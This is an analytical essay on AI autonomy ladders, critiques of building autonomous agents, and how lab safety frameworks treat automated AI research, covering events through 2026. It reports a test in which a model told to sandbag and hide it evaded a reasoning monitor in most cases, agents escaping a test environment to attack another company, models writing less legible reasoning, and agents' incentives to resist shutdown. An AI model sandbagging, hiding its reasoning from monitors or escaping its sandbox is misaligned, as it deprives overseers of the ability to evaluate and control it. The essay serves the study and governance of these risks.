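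Combining high automation with high human control is not always best. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, and people play the piano because they enjoy doing it themselves. People can also have too much control, which is why some railways have systems that stop drivers from taking bends too fast. Shneiderman's main example of too much automation is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its designers believed that an automatic flight-control system could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and pilots had no training in overriding it.

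Shneiderman's best illustration is a machine that gives pain relief after surgery. A simple drip delivers a fixed dose, so it has little automation or human control. A more automated machine could use sensors to choose doses, but no sensor can measure how much pain the patient feels. In a third design, the patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, with a lockout of six to ten minutes to prevent an overdose. Shneiderman prefers a fourth, in which the patient squeezes the trigger and software adjusts the dose to the patient and the disease. This design has more automation than the simple trigger and more human control than the sensor-driven machine, so it doesn't fit sensibly on a single scale.

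The best reply is that a camera is an easy case. The photographer chooses the subject and the camera sets the focus, so both have plenty to decide. But a person and a machine can't both have the final say on the same decision, and an automated AI researcher would take over some of the decisions that scientists now make. Shneiderman also acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy.

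His complaint about the ladders still holds despite this reply, because a single scale hides designs that people want. Claude Code's users, for example, seem to want a lot of control over the agent's plan and a lot of automation in carrying it out. But he hasn't shown that good design can keep every kind of agent under control.

### Do levels only describe?

A company can reply that its levels describe systems without recommending any of them. SAE's committee says this about its levels of driving automation, though carmakers treat them as a ranking anyway. Better support for the reply is that some critics of autonomy have published their own set of levels.

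*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts systems by how much of a program the AI model controls. The paper is by four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

| Type of system | What the model controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Only its own output | The whole program |
| Router | Which of several set paths to take | How each path works |
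| Tool call | How to run a function | Which functions to run |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including writing and running new code | Nothing |

They want developers to adopt levels like these so that people can see the risks rising. They consider how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, efficiency and safety. More autonomy can make an agent more helpful and efficient, but they conclude that it also increases the risks to privacy, safety and security. At the first four levels, for example, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can stop it from contacting outsiders. But an agent that writes and runs its own code could open a security hole that nobody foresaw.

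Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control. They point to a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and only people comparing different warning systems discovered the mistake.

Mitchell and colleagues' table of autonomy levels would put today's coding agents at the top because these agents routinely write and run new code, even though a user often approves each command. Elsewhere they define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". That definition fits their argument better, but it excludes many of the agents on sale. They also reviewed research and product descriptions instead of measuring how often agents cause harm, so they show that risks plausibly rise with autonomy, but not how fast.

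"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" finds no clear benefit from full autonomy. That conclusion is harder to defend now that Claude has found a major algorithm with no human input. The result is a good argument for autonomy in mathematics, where a wrong proof does little damage before someone checks it. It is much weaker evidence for autonomy in agents that can move money or delete files.

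This ladder shows that a set of levels can describe something its designers don't want anyone to build. Google DeepMind's researchers can defend their levels in the same way, because they say that capability doesn't determine how autonomous a system should be. That defence is weaker for OpenAI, whose leaders drew up their levels to track progress towards AGI. OpenAI has also gone beyond description by promising an automated AI researcher by a particular month. However, its current version of that goal includes human supervision, so it isn't a promise of full autonomy.

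### Is AGI the wrong goal?

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to the goal that the ladders are supposed to lead to. They describe six traps that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes all of them worse. Three are especially relevant to autonomy:

- **Illusion of consensus.** People use the same word and don't notice that they want different things.
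- **Presuming value-neutrality.** A political or ethical choice looks like a technical one.
- **Goal lottery.** Money, fashion or luck decides which goal wins, regardless of merit.

The second trap is closest to the objection about natural endpoints. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous", but engineers can't discover in a laboratory whether people should want highly autonomous systems. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the same charter as an example of a goal lottery, because it defines AGI by economically valuable work. They credit Google DeepMind's researchers with avoiding the illusion of consensus by openly discussing disagreements over AGI.

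Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing many specific goals instead of a single vague one. OpenAI could fairly reply that its goal of building an automated research intern by a set date is much more specific than AGI. If the field must have one unifying goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". That is even vaguer than AGI, and every AI company would say it was already pursuing that goal.

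Their case for variety is stronger. They recall that researchers neglected deep learning, the basis of modern AI, for decades while the industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. If the largest labs all concentrate on agents, they could miss a better approach in the same way. But this is an argument against every lab having the same goal, and it would apply equally if they were all building tools.

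### Could AI do science without acting?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues set out a research plan for an alternative to agents, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it (Bengio, Cohen et al., *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025).

Some researchers worry about AI agents because nobody knows how to specify a goal without leaving loopholes. An AI could also learn a goal that produces good behaviour in training and bad behaviour later. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being shut down and to acquire more resources. They don't know how likely a catastrophe is, but think its possible severity justifies looking for a safer design.

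The Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories to explain the available data, and a second part uses these theories to answer questions with probabilities. In simplified form:

P(answer) = sum over theories of P(answer if the theory is true) × P(theory given the data)

Suppose one theory has a probability of 70% and predicts a 90% chance that a drug will work, while a rival theory has a probability of 30% and predicts a 20% chance. The system's answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. The system could also identify experiments for which the two theories predict different results, because those results would show which theory to trust. Scientists could then decide whether to run the experiments.

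A system that only makes predictions can still influence events. For example, its election forecast might change how people vote and so come true. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking for predictions about an imaginary world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no effect. They also want a training objective that doesn't depend on what happens in the real world after the AI answers.

Bengio and colleagues don't expect agents to disappear. One intended use of their Scientist AI is as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm, and blocks the action if the probability is above a set limit. OpenAI's Auto-review already uses AI models to check agents' actions, but Bengio and colleagues want the checker to have no goals of its own, so that it has no reason to deceive anyone.

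OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture suggests that AI can make important discoveries, at least in mathematics, without spending days acting in the world. It doesn't show that the Scientist AI would work, because the model that found the proof wasn't built to that design. The Scientist AI would also have to compete with agents, which may be more useful and better at learning.

### Why tools tend to become agents

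In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern (2016) makes the classic argument that tools will lose out to agents. He begins with what customers want. A driver who asks Google Maps for a route really wants to be at their destination, ideally without driving.

People also slow machines down. If a person's share of the time a process takes is h, then speeding up all the other steps can make the whole process at most

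1/h

times faster. A trader who accounts for half the delay in a trading system limits any improvement to a doubling of speed, however good the software becomes. As AI gets faster, the person takes up a larger share of the remaining time, so companies have more to gain by removing them.

Sometimes keeping a person involved also makes the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, strong players chose most of the moves themselves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from the programs' suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

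Gwern's more original argument is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the temperature at which a material melts, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to the nearest degree. If someone else picks the test temperatures at random, the program will need about 1,000 tests. If it can choose each temperature, it can halve the remaining range every time and finish in about 10. Similarly, AlphaGo began by learning to predict human moves but became superhuman by playing against itself.

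There is a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can match a tool when action is useless and beat it when action helps. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act.

That condition matters a lot outside mathematics. An employee with the password to the company's bank account can do everything an employee without it can, but most companies still don't give everyone the password. The proof compares the best an agent could do with the best a tool could do, but a buyer also has to consider what happens when the agent makes a mistake.

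Like Hassabis's appeal to DeepMind's game-playing systems, the argument about learning is weaker as a case for autonomous products, because a model can choose its own examples during training and still be sold as a tool. Gwern counts even a network's choice of which part of a picture to examine as a kind of action, and that choice is very different from sending emails unsupervised.

The economic argument has held up better. Companies with different missions, including Microsoft AI and Thinking Machines Lab, ended up promoting agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superintelligence, similarly argues that labs build agents because it makes business sense and users want them. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents. He also cites Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that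 specialised tools would win economically despite the advantages of agents. Tools with specialised data, such as AlphaFold, have done well, but Drexler's prediction looks wrong for general office work and programming.

Turning a tool into an agent can also be very easy. Gwern quotes Holden Karnofsky, who had defended tool AI a few years earlier. In Karnofsky's account, both kinds of program calculate the best action, which a tool then displays and an agent carries out. This difference makes the tool safer, but a programmer may need only a few lines of code to remove it.

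### Leaving out one combination

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a much narrower restriction than giving up agents in general. Aguirre, a physicist, wants governments to prevent only systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He sees little problem with an auction-bidding bot, which is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, or with AlphaGo, which is highly capable but narrow. He thinks systems with two of the three properties are useful but need careful management.

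His "Tool AI" therefore includes some narrow agents, as long as people can control them. He doesn't claim such systems are harmless, and compares the difference between Tool AI and full AGI to that between a chainsaw and a pet tiger. He answers Amodei's "country of geniuses" by pointing out that the world already has millions of human geniuses, whom AI tools could help. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer this way, and calls that "a real cost".

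Aguirre would enforce the limit mainly by capping the computing power that companies can use to train and run AI. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would also face strict liability and would have to pay for harm even if nobody proved them careless. They could avoid this liability by showing that their systems were weak, narrow or passive, or had strong enough safeguards.

The biggest difficulty, which Aguirre concedes in a footnote, is that greatly increasing any one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Karnofsky's two kinds of program show why. Once a company has a highly capable general model, autonomy is the only one of the three properties it can still hold back, and it may be the easiest to add.

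A company is unlikely to limit autonomy on its own, as Microsoft AI's turn towards agents suggests. This supports Aguirre's view that governments would have to set the limit. To do so, a regulator would need to rate performance, generality and autonomy separately, as Google DeepMind's researchers already do. Their levels would be more useful here than a single scale that ends in AGI.

### What do the labs want autonomy for?

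AI companies also give positive reasons for building more autonomous agents. Much valuable work takes days or months, and Amodei's virtual biologist would have to run a long series of experiments to turn an idea into a treatment. In September 2026 OpenAI said that automated research could make advanced AI cheaper, help protect critical infrastructure, and produce defences against dangerous agents. It added that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety and on alignment, which means making AI behave as people intend.

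These are good reasons to build systems that can work for a long time, but much weaker reasons to remove supervision, because long projects usually have plenty of it. A doctoral student may spend four years on one problem and still meet their supervisor every week.

OpenAI also rejected the idea that its research has a natural endpoint. It wrote that the benefits of automated research do not mean that rapid recursive self-improvement is "necessarily an outcome we should pursue". It said the decision must depend on whether people can keep control and on informed democratic choices. OpenAI can want an automated researcher without wanting AI that rapidly builds its own successors. But its five levels have no stopping point before AI that does the work of a whole organisation, so someone who read only the list would not learn of this reservation.

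### The November 2026 dispute

In late November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions over to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand over authority to such systems. People who hold this view often cite self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less.

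Rivals were already criticising the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, told Mills that expecting a handover was extraordinarily common among people in AI safety, though not all of them welcomed it.

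Mills also collected Amodei's earlier remarks. In February, Amodei argued for handing "life-critical" decisions to AI, adding that society would need time to adapt. In 2024, he imagined AI systems leading research groups and giving orders to people. But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Mills (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei distinguished AI that governs from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He opposed the first and thought the second desirable in many cases. According to Castro, he compared government by AI to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it were more efficient. He also wanted limits on AI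 that develops its successors without enough human supervision.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that the Anthropic chief had not addressed his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is a good one, and it shows what is wrong with the argument from self-driving cars. Everybody agrees that crashes are bad, so statistics can show whether a person or a computer drives better. Governing involves deciding what counts as better, and more intelligence won't necessarily resolve people's disagreements about that. An autonomy ladder obscures the difference because handing over a car journey and handing over a government both look like steps in the same direction.

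The distinction is less clear in some cases. An AI that led a research institute would be doing a job, but it might also decide which diseases to study first. People could also lose control without deliberately giving it up. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. If that happened, elected governments might still approve every important decision, but without understanding what they were approving, like a user who clicks "yes" on everything.

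Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Suleyman agreed with him. The charge is largely fair, since OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse act for their users much as other companies' agents do. But it also applies to Anthropic, which in August replaced most user approvals in Claude Code with automated checks by default. The companies' positions on superintelligence are therefore a poor guide to how much autonomy they give the agents they sell.

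### Wording or building?

If every lab rewrote its roadmap so that no level of autonomy ranked above another, Shneiderman would have much less to object to. Bengio, Aguirre and Mitchell would still object as before, because the labs would be selling the same agents.

| Critics | Main target | Most damaging reply | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shneiderman | Wording | Only one party can have the final say on a decision | A single scale hides designs with high automation and high control |
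| Blili-Hamelin and colleagues | The choice of goal | Some milestones are already specific | Wanting autonomy is a value judgement, and the field needs variety |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Building fully autonomous agents | Their top level includes closely supervised coding agents | Agents that nobody can veto need a much stronger justification |
| Bengio and colleagues | Building general-purpose agents | Agents are more useful to customers | Some science may not need agents, and agents need independent checks |
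| Aguirre | Building one combination | A capable general model is easy to make autonomous | A limit is possible, but probably only if governments enforce it |

The complaint about wording is the easiest for the labs to accept, because they would give up almost nothing. The objections to building agents matter more but are less certain, because they depend on how likely advanced agents are to escape human control, which nobody can yet estimate well, and on how much people would lose by doing without them.

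Gwern's argument is the strongest reply to the critics of agents. It gives reasons to expect pressure towards more autonomy, but it doesn't show that this pressure ends in full autonomy. Lifts, for example, once had human operators, and automatic controls replaced them almost everywhere. Software now controls which lift comes and when the doors open, and Shneiderman notes that backup systems stop the lift from falling even if a cable breaks. But passengers still choose the floor, and few people would think a lift more advanced if it chose for them. Firefighters can also override the controls.

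## Why is automated research both a goal and a danger threshold?

OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, yet its own safety rules treat a very similar system as a reason to stop development. AI that speeds up research could produce medicines and better defences sooner, but it could also produce dangerous AI faster than people can learn to control it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework with danger thresholds, which are capability levels at which the company has said stronger safeguards are needed. All three frameworks include thresholds for automated AI research, so a company can end up testing the same ability both to measure its progress and to check whether it needs stronger safeguards.

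### Where each company draws the line

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model is High if its effect, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, is like giving each of them "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of that would be "a superhuman research-scientist agent". Another would be several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace, measured by improvements as large as the one from o1 to its successor, o3.

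The framework specifically requires tighter security for a High model, to make it harder to steal. For a Critical model, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards. A merely competent automated researcher might stay below Critical, but a brilliant one would reach it. So the better OpenAI does at its 2028 goal, the closer it comes to having to halt development.

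OpenAI introduced these thresholds in April 2025, when it split up an older category called Model Autonomy. Self-improvement became a "tracked" category with thresholds. "Long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, became a research category because OpenAI thought its understanding of the threat was immature. This split fits the distinction between capability and autonomy quite well, since an agent isn't dangerous just because it can work alone on spreadsheets for a week. But long unsupervised work, which counts as progress under OpenAI's milestones, now has no danger threshold of its own.

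Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to have a threshold much closer to OpenAI's intern. Its 2025 versions set one threshold at AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and another at AI that dramatically sped up progress. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it replaced the entry-level researcher with large, top-tier research teams as the benchmark.

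Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 and updated the announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), in April 2026. The third version extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities. This matters because a lab could use an automated researcher for years without selling it.

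| Framework | Lower or earlier threshold | Higher or later threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Like a mid-career engineering assistant for every researcher | Fully automated AI research |
| Anthropic, 2025 and then 2026 | Fully automates an entry-level researcher's work | Automates or dramatically speeds up the work of large, top-tier teams |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Has substantially sped up AI progress | Can fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost |

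In 2025, a system that could fully replace a junior researcher would have crossed a danger threshold at Anthropic, while OpenAI was promising an AI research intern as an achievement. Anthropic's standard was higher, because replacing a junior researcher means doing the whole job, while OpenAI's intern only has to do well-defined tasks under direction.

Anthropic can reasonably defend its change on the grounds that automating junior work doesn't in itself cause a catastrophe. But raising a danger threshold as models approach it invites the same suspicion as redefining a goal shortly before meeting it. In November 2025 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.5 was below the entry-level threshold, but found it increasingly hard to be confident about such judgements. Three months later it had replaced that threshold with a higher one.

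OpenAI changed less in 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices fit new California and European Union laws, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In August it promised to revise the Preparedness Framework, but in November it was still using the High and Critical levels.

### Did the research intern cross OpenAI's threshold?

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its newest model, stated that Astra did not reach the High threshold for self-improvement. Three days later, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern.

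The two statements can both be true, because a mid-career engineer is much more useful than an intern. OpenAI's most relevant test used 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. That seems like the work of a very good intern, but OpenAI reported that the result was below the score it had set as an indication of High capability.

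OpenAI defines High by a model's effect on its researchers, but most of its tests measure how well a model does set tasks, such as training a small language model quickly. The records of how researchers used agents, which OpenAI published with the intern announcement, are closer to what the threshold describes. They mostly predate Astra's release, so they couldn't have settled its rating, but the same kind of data should be central to later ratings.

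About ten weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it High for self-improvement, while the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below that level (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026)). OpenAI called Astra the first model it was "deploying externally" to reach High, which leaves open whether an internal model reached that level earlier.

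The High rating for self-improvement probably changed little in practice. OpenAI had already rated both GPT-6 Astra and its successor Critical for cybersecurity, which required much stricter controls. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) credited the company with admitting that the model had reached High "rather than dodging". He also noted its extra monitoring and alignment checks, but didn't expect them to be enough when they mattered most.

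OpenAI made both decisions itself. It declared the intern finished "according to our measurements". For danger thresholds, its Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. Top leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. This gives safety staff a formal role, but the people with the final say also want the 2028 goal to succeed.

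*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on an AI safety forum, argues that independent bodies should decide instead. It points out that in the report on GPT-5.5, an earlier model, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluator. The self-improvement section of GPT-6 Astra's report also describes only OpenAI's own tests, although outside organisations had tested the model's hacking skills and how easy its reasoning was to monitor. The essay also objects that OpenAI never defined "superhuman research-scientist" or the safeguards that would allow work on a Critical model to continue. Both criticisms seem right to me, and the second is easier to fix.

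Outside evaluators would share OpenAI's problem that tests can underestimate a model that deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag and to hide it, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases on one test, compared with nearly all of them for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging. These models were following instructions, so the result doesn't suggest that Astra faked its self-improvement scores, but it does make a score below a danger threshold weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

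### The training pause of summer 2026

OpenAI did slow down in 2026, but for security reasons. In July some of its agents got out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service its training runs used to execute code, then restored it with heavy restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release.

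The second round of restrictions came on 7 August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical for cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security rules.

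Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, according to OpenAI. GPUs for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

OpenAI published percentages, not GPU counts, but the relative sizes can be calculated from them. Call Astra's starting allocation 100. It lost 59.2, and other models gained 85% of that, or 50.32. This was a 17.2% increase for the other models, so they must have started with about 50.32 / 0.172, or 293.

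| | Before | A week later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 | −59% |
| Other models | 293 | 343 | +17% |
| Total | 393 | 384 | −2% |

The restriction cut Astra's share of this work from about a quarter to about a tenth, but the programme's total fell by only around 2%. GPUs are expensive, and researchers quickly found other uses for them.

The July restrictions, by contrast, affected a service that many training runs depended on, and OpenAI reported a sharp fall in computing power for reinforcement learning while teams rebuilt their workflows. The comparison suggests that restricting the most dangerous model would do little to slow a whole research programme, and that a government or company with that aim should restrict something all the models share, such as total computing power.

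That conclusion needs some caution because the August figures cover one week and only the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. Most of Astra's runs between 20 July and 6 August were also meant to test the new safety and security measures, so some of the later fall in its allocation could reflect those tests finishing. And an hour of computing on an older model may be worth much less to OpenAI than an hour on Astra, so frontier work could have slowed considerably even though the total hardly changed.

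OpenAI imposed the August restrictions to keep a model with dangerous hacking skills in secure environments, not to slow research, and moving other experiments to weaker models is consistent with that aim. The company also accepted extra computing use and delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

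The episode suggests what might happen if a model became Critical for self-improvement, because the framework sets the same requirement for both categories. OpenAI must halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards. That halt can be partial and fairly short. For Astra, OpenAI announced stricter controls at once, let compliant work continue, and released the model 27 days after its warning.

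### What did Pachocki warn about?

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the essay *An Alien Mind* on the day the company announced its intern. According to Kahn, he wrote that the risks of AI were "unfortunately going to grow from here". His main worry was that OpenAI was losing one of its best ways to check what its models were doing.

That method is to read a model's chain of thought, the working it writes down before it answers. It is less useful if the model can control what it writes there, or can solve hard problems without writing anything. Astra had become much better at both. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated time horizons like METR's for maths problems solved without written reasoning, and got 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would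 inflate its result.

Automated research makes oversight harder because nobody can check weeks of work by hundreds of agents, as they could a single answer, without a trustworthy record of why the agents did what they did. Pachocki expected confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress in general. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer".

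He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on shared safety standards. He also wanted the labs' safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce them.

In the essay, Pachocki's strongest reason for quickly training much smarter models was the need to build defences against dangerous AI. Kahn found this argument circular, but it isn't quite, because better AI could help defenders more than attackers. Pachocki would still have to show that defences improve faster than the threats, and OpenAI itself wrote that it "cannot assume" safety work will keep pace. Every lab, including the least careful one, can also use the same argument to justify continuing.

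### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei proposed a more specific limit in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but wants a law that would make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The law would also require outside testing and let the government block risky training.

The 60-to-90-day wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, and it has a larger relative effect the faster that improvement is going. If a lab takes 180 days to build each generation, the wait makes the cycle a third to a half longer. If AI has cut the cycle to 28 days, the pace OpenAI gives as an example of Critical self-improvement, the wait makes it three to four times as long. A lab that had to wait 60 days each time could complete at most about six such generations a year, however quickly the AI worked.

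The true delay would be shorter than these calculations imply, because they assume that the lab does nothing useful while it waits. It could keep using the previous model, much as OpenAI's researchers moved to other models in August, and would lose only the extra help that the new model could have given. The law would also need a test for "much stronger", since a lab could otherwise avoid the wait by releasing a series of small improvements.

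A waiting period of two to three months doesn't seem excessive for the checks involved. Four weeks after OpenAI shut down its code service, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for the new security measures. That was one company fixing problems it had already found, whereas the waiting period would have to give evaluators time to find new ones.

### Does a public milestone help oversight?

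OpenAI argues that people can't have an informed say in how AI develops unless they know what is happening inside the labs. It wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Safety reports usually accompany a model's release, so they reveal little about systems that a lab uses only for its own research. A milestone can fill part of that gap by giving a company an occasion to publish numbers that few would otherwise volunteer. When the September deadline arrived, OpenAI published figures on its researchers' use of agents, how often the agents needed help, and how its GPU allocation changed after the restrictions.

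A goal with a date also gives outsiders something to prepare for. A regulator who takes the March 2028 target seriously can start hiring evaluators now instead of waiting for a model to cross a danger threshold.

The opposing argument is that if OpenAI reports that agents are speeding up its research, a competitor such as Anthropic has a reason to automate faster. Safety rules can weaken in the process. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* drew attention to a provision in the 2025 framework that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a provision could allow one careless company to lower the standard for others.

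The events of summer 2026 are mildly reassuring about this pressure. OpenAI paused important training less than two months before its deadline and still declared the intern finished on time. But the pause did little to threaten that goal, because OpenAI's agents could already meet the loose definition of an intern. Pausing would be far harder in early 2028 if the automated researcher were almost working and a rival were close behind.

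Much of the benefit to oversight comes from the published measurements, and OpenAI could report its agents' success rates and use of computing power every quarter without setting a target. If it keeps the target, it could at least attach conditions. OpenAI has named the month in which it wants an automated researcher, but its framework doesn't specify the safeguards it would need if that researcher turned out to be Critical.
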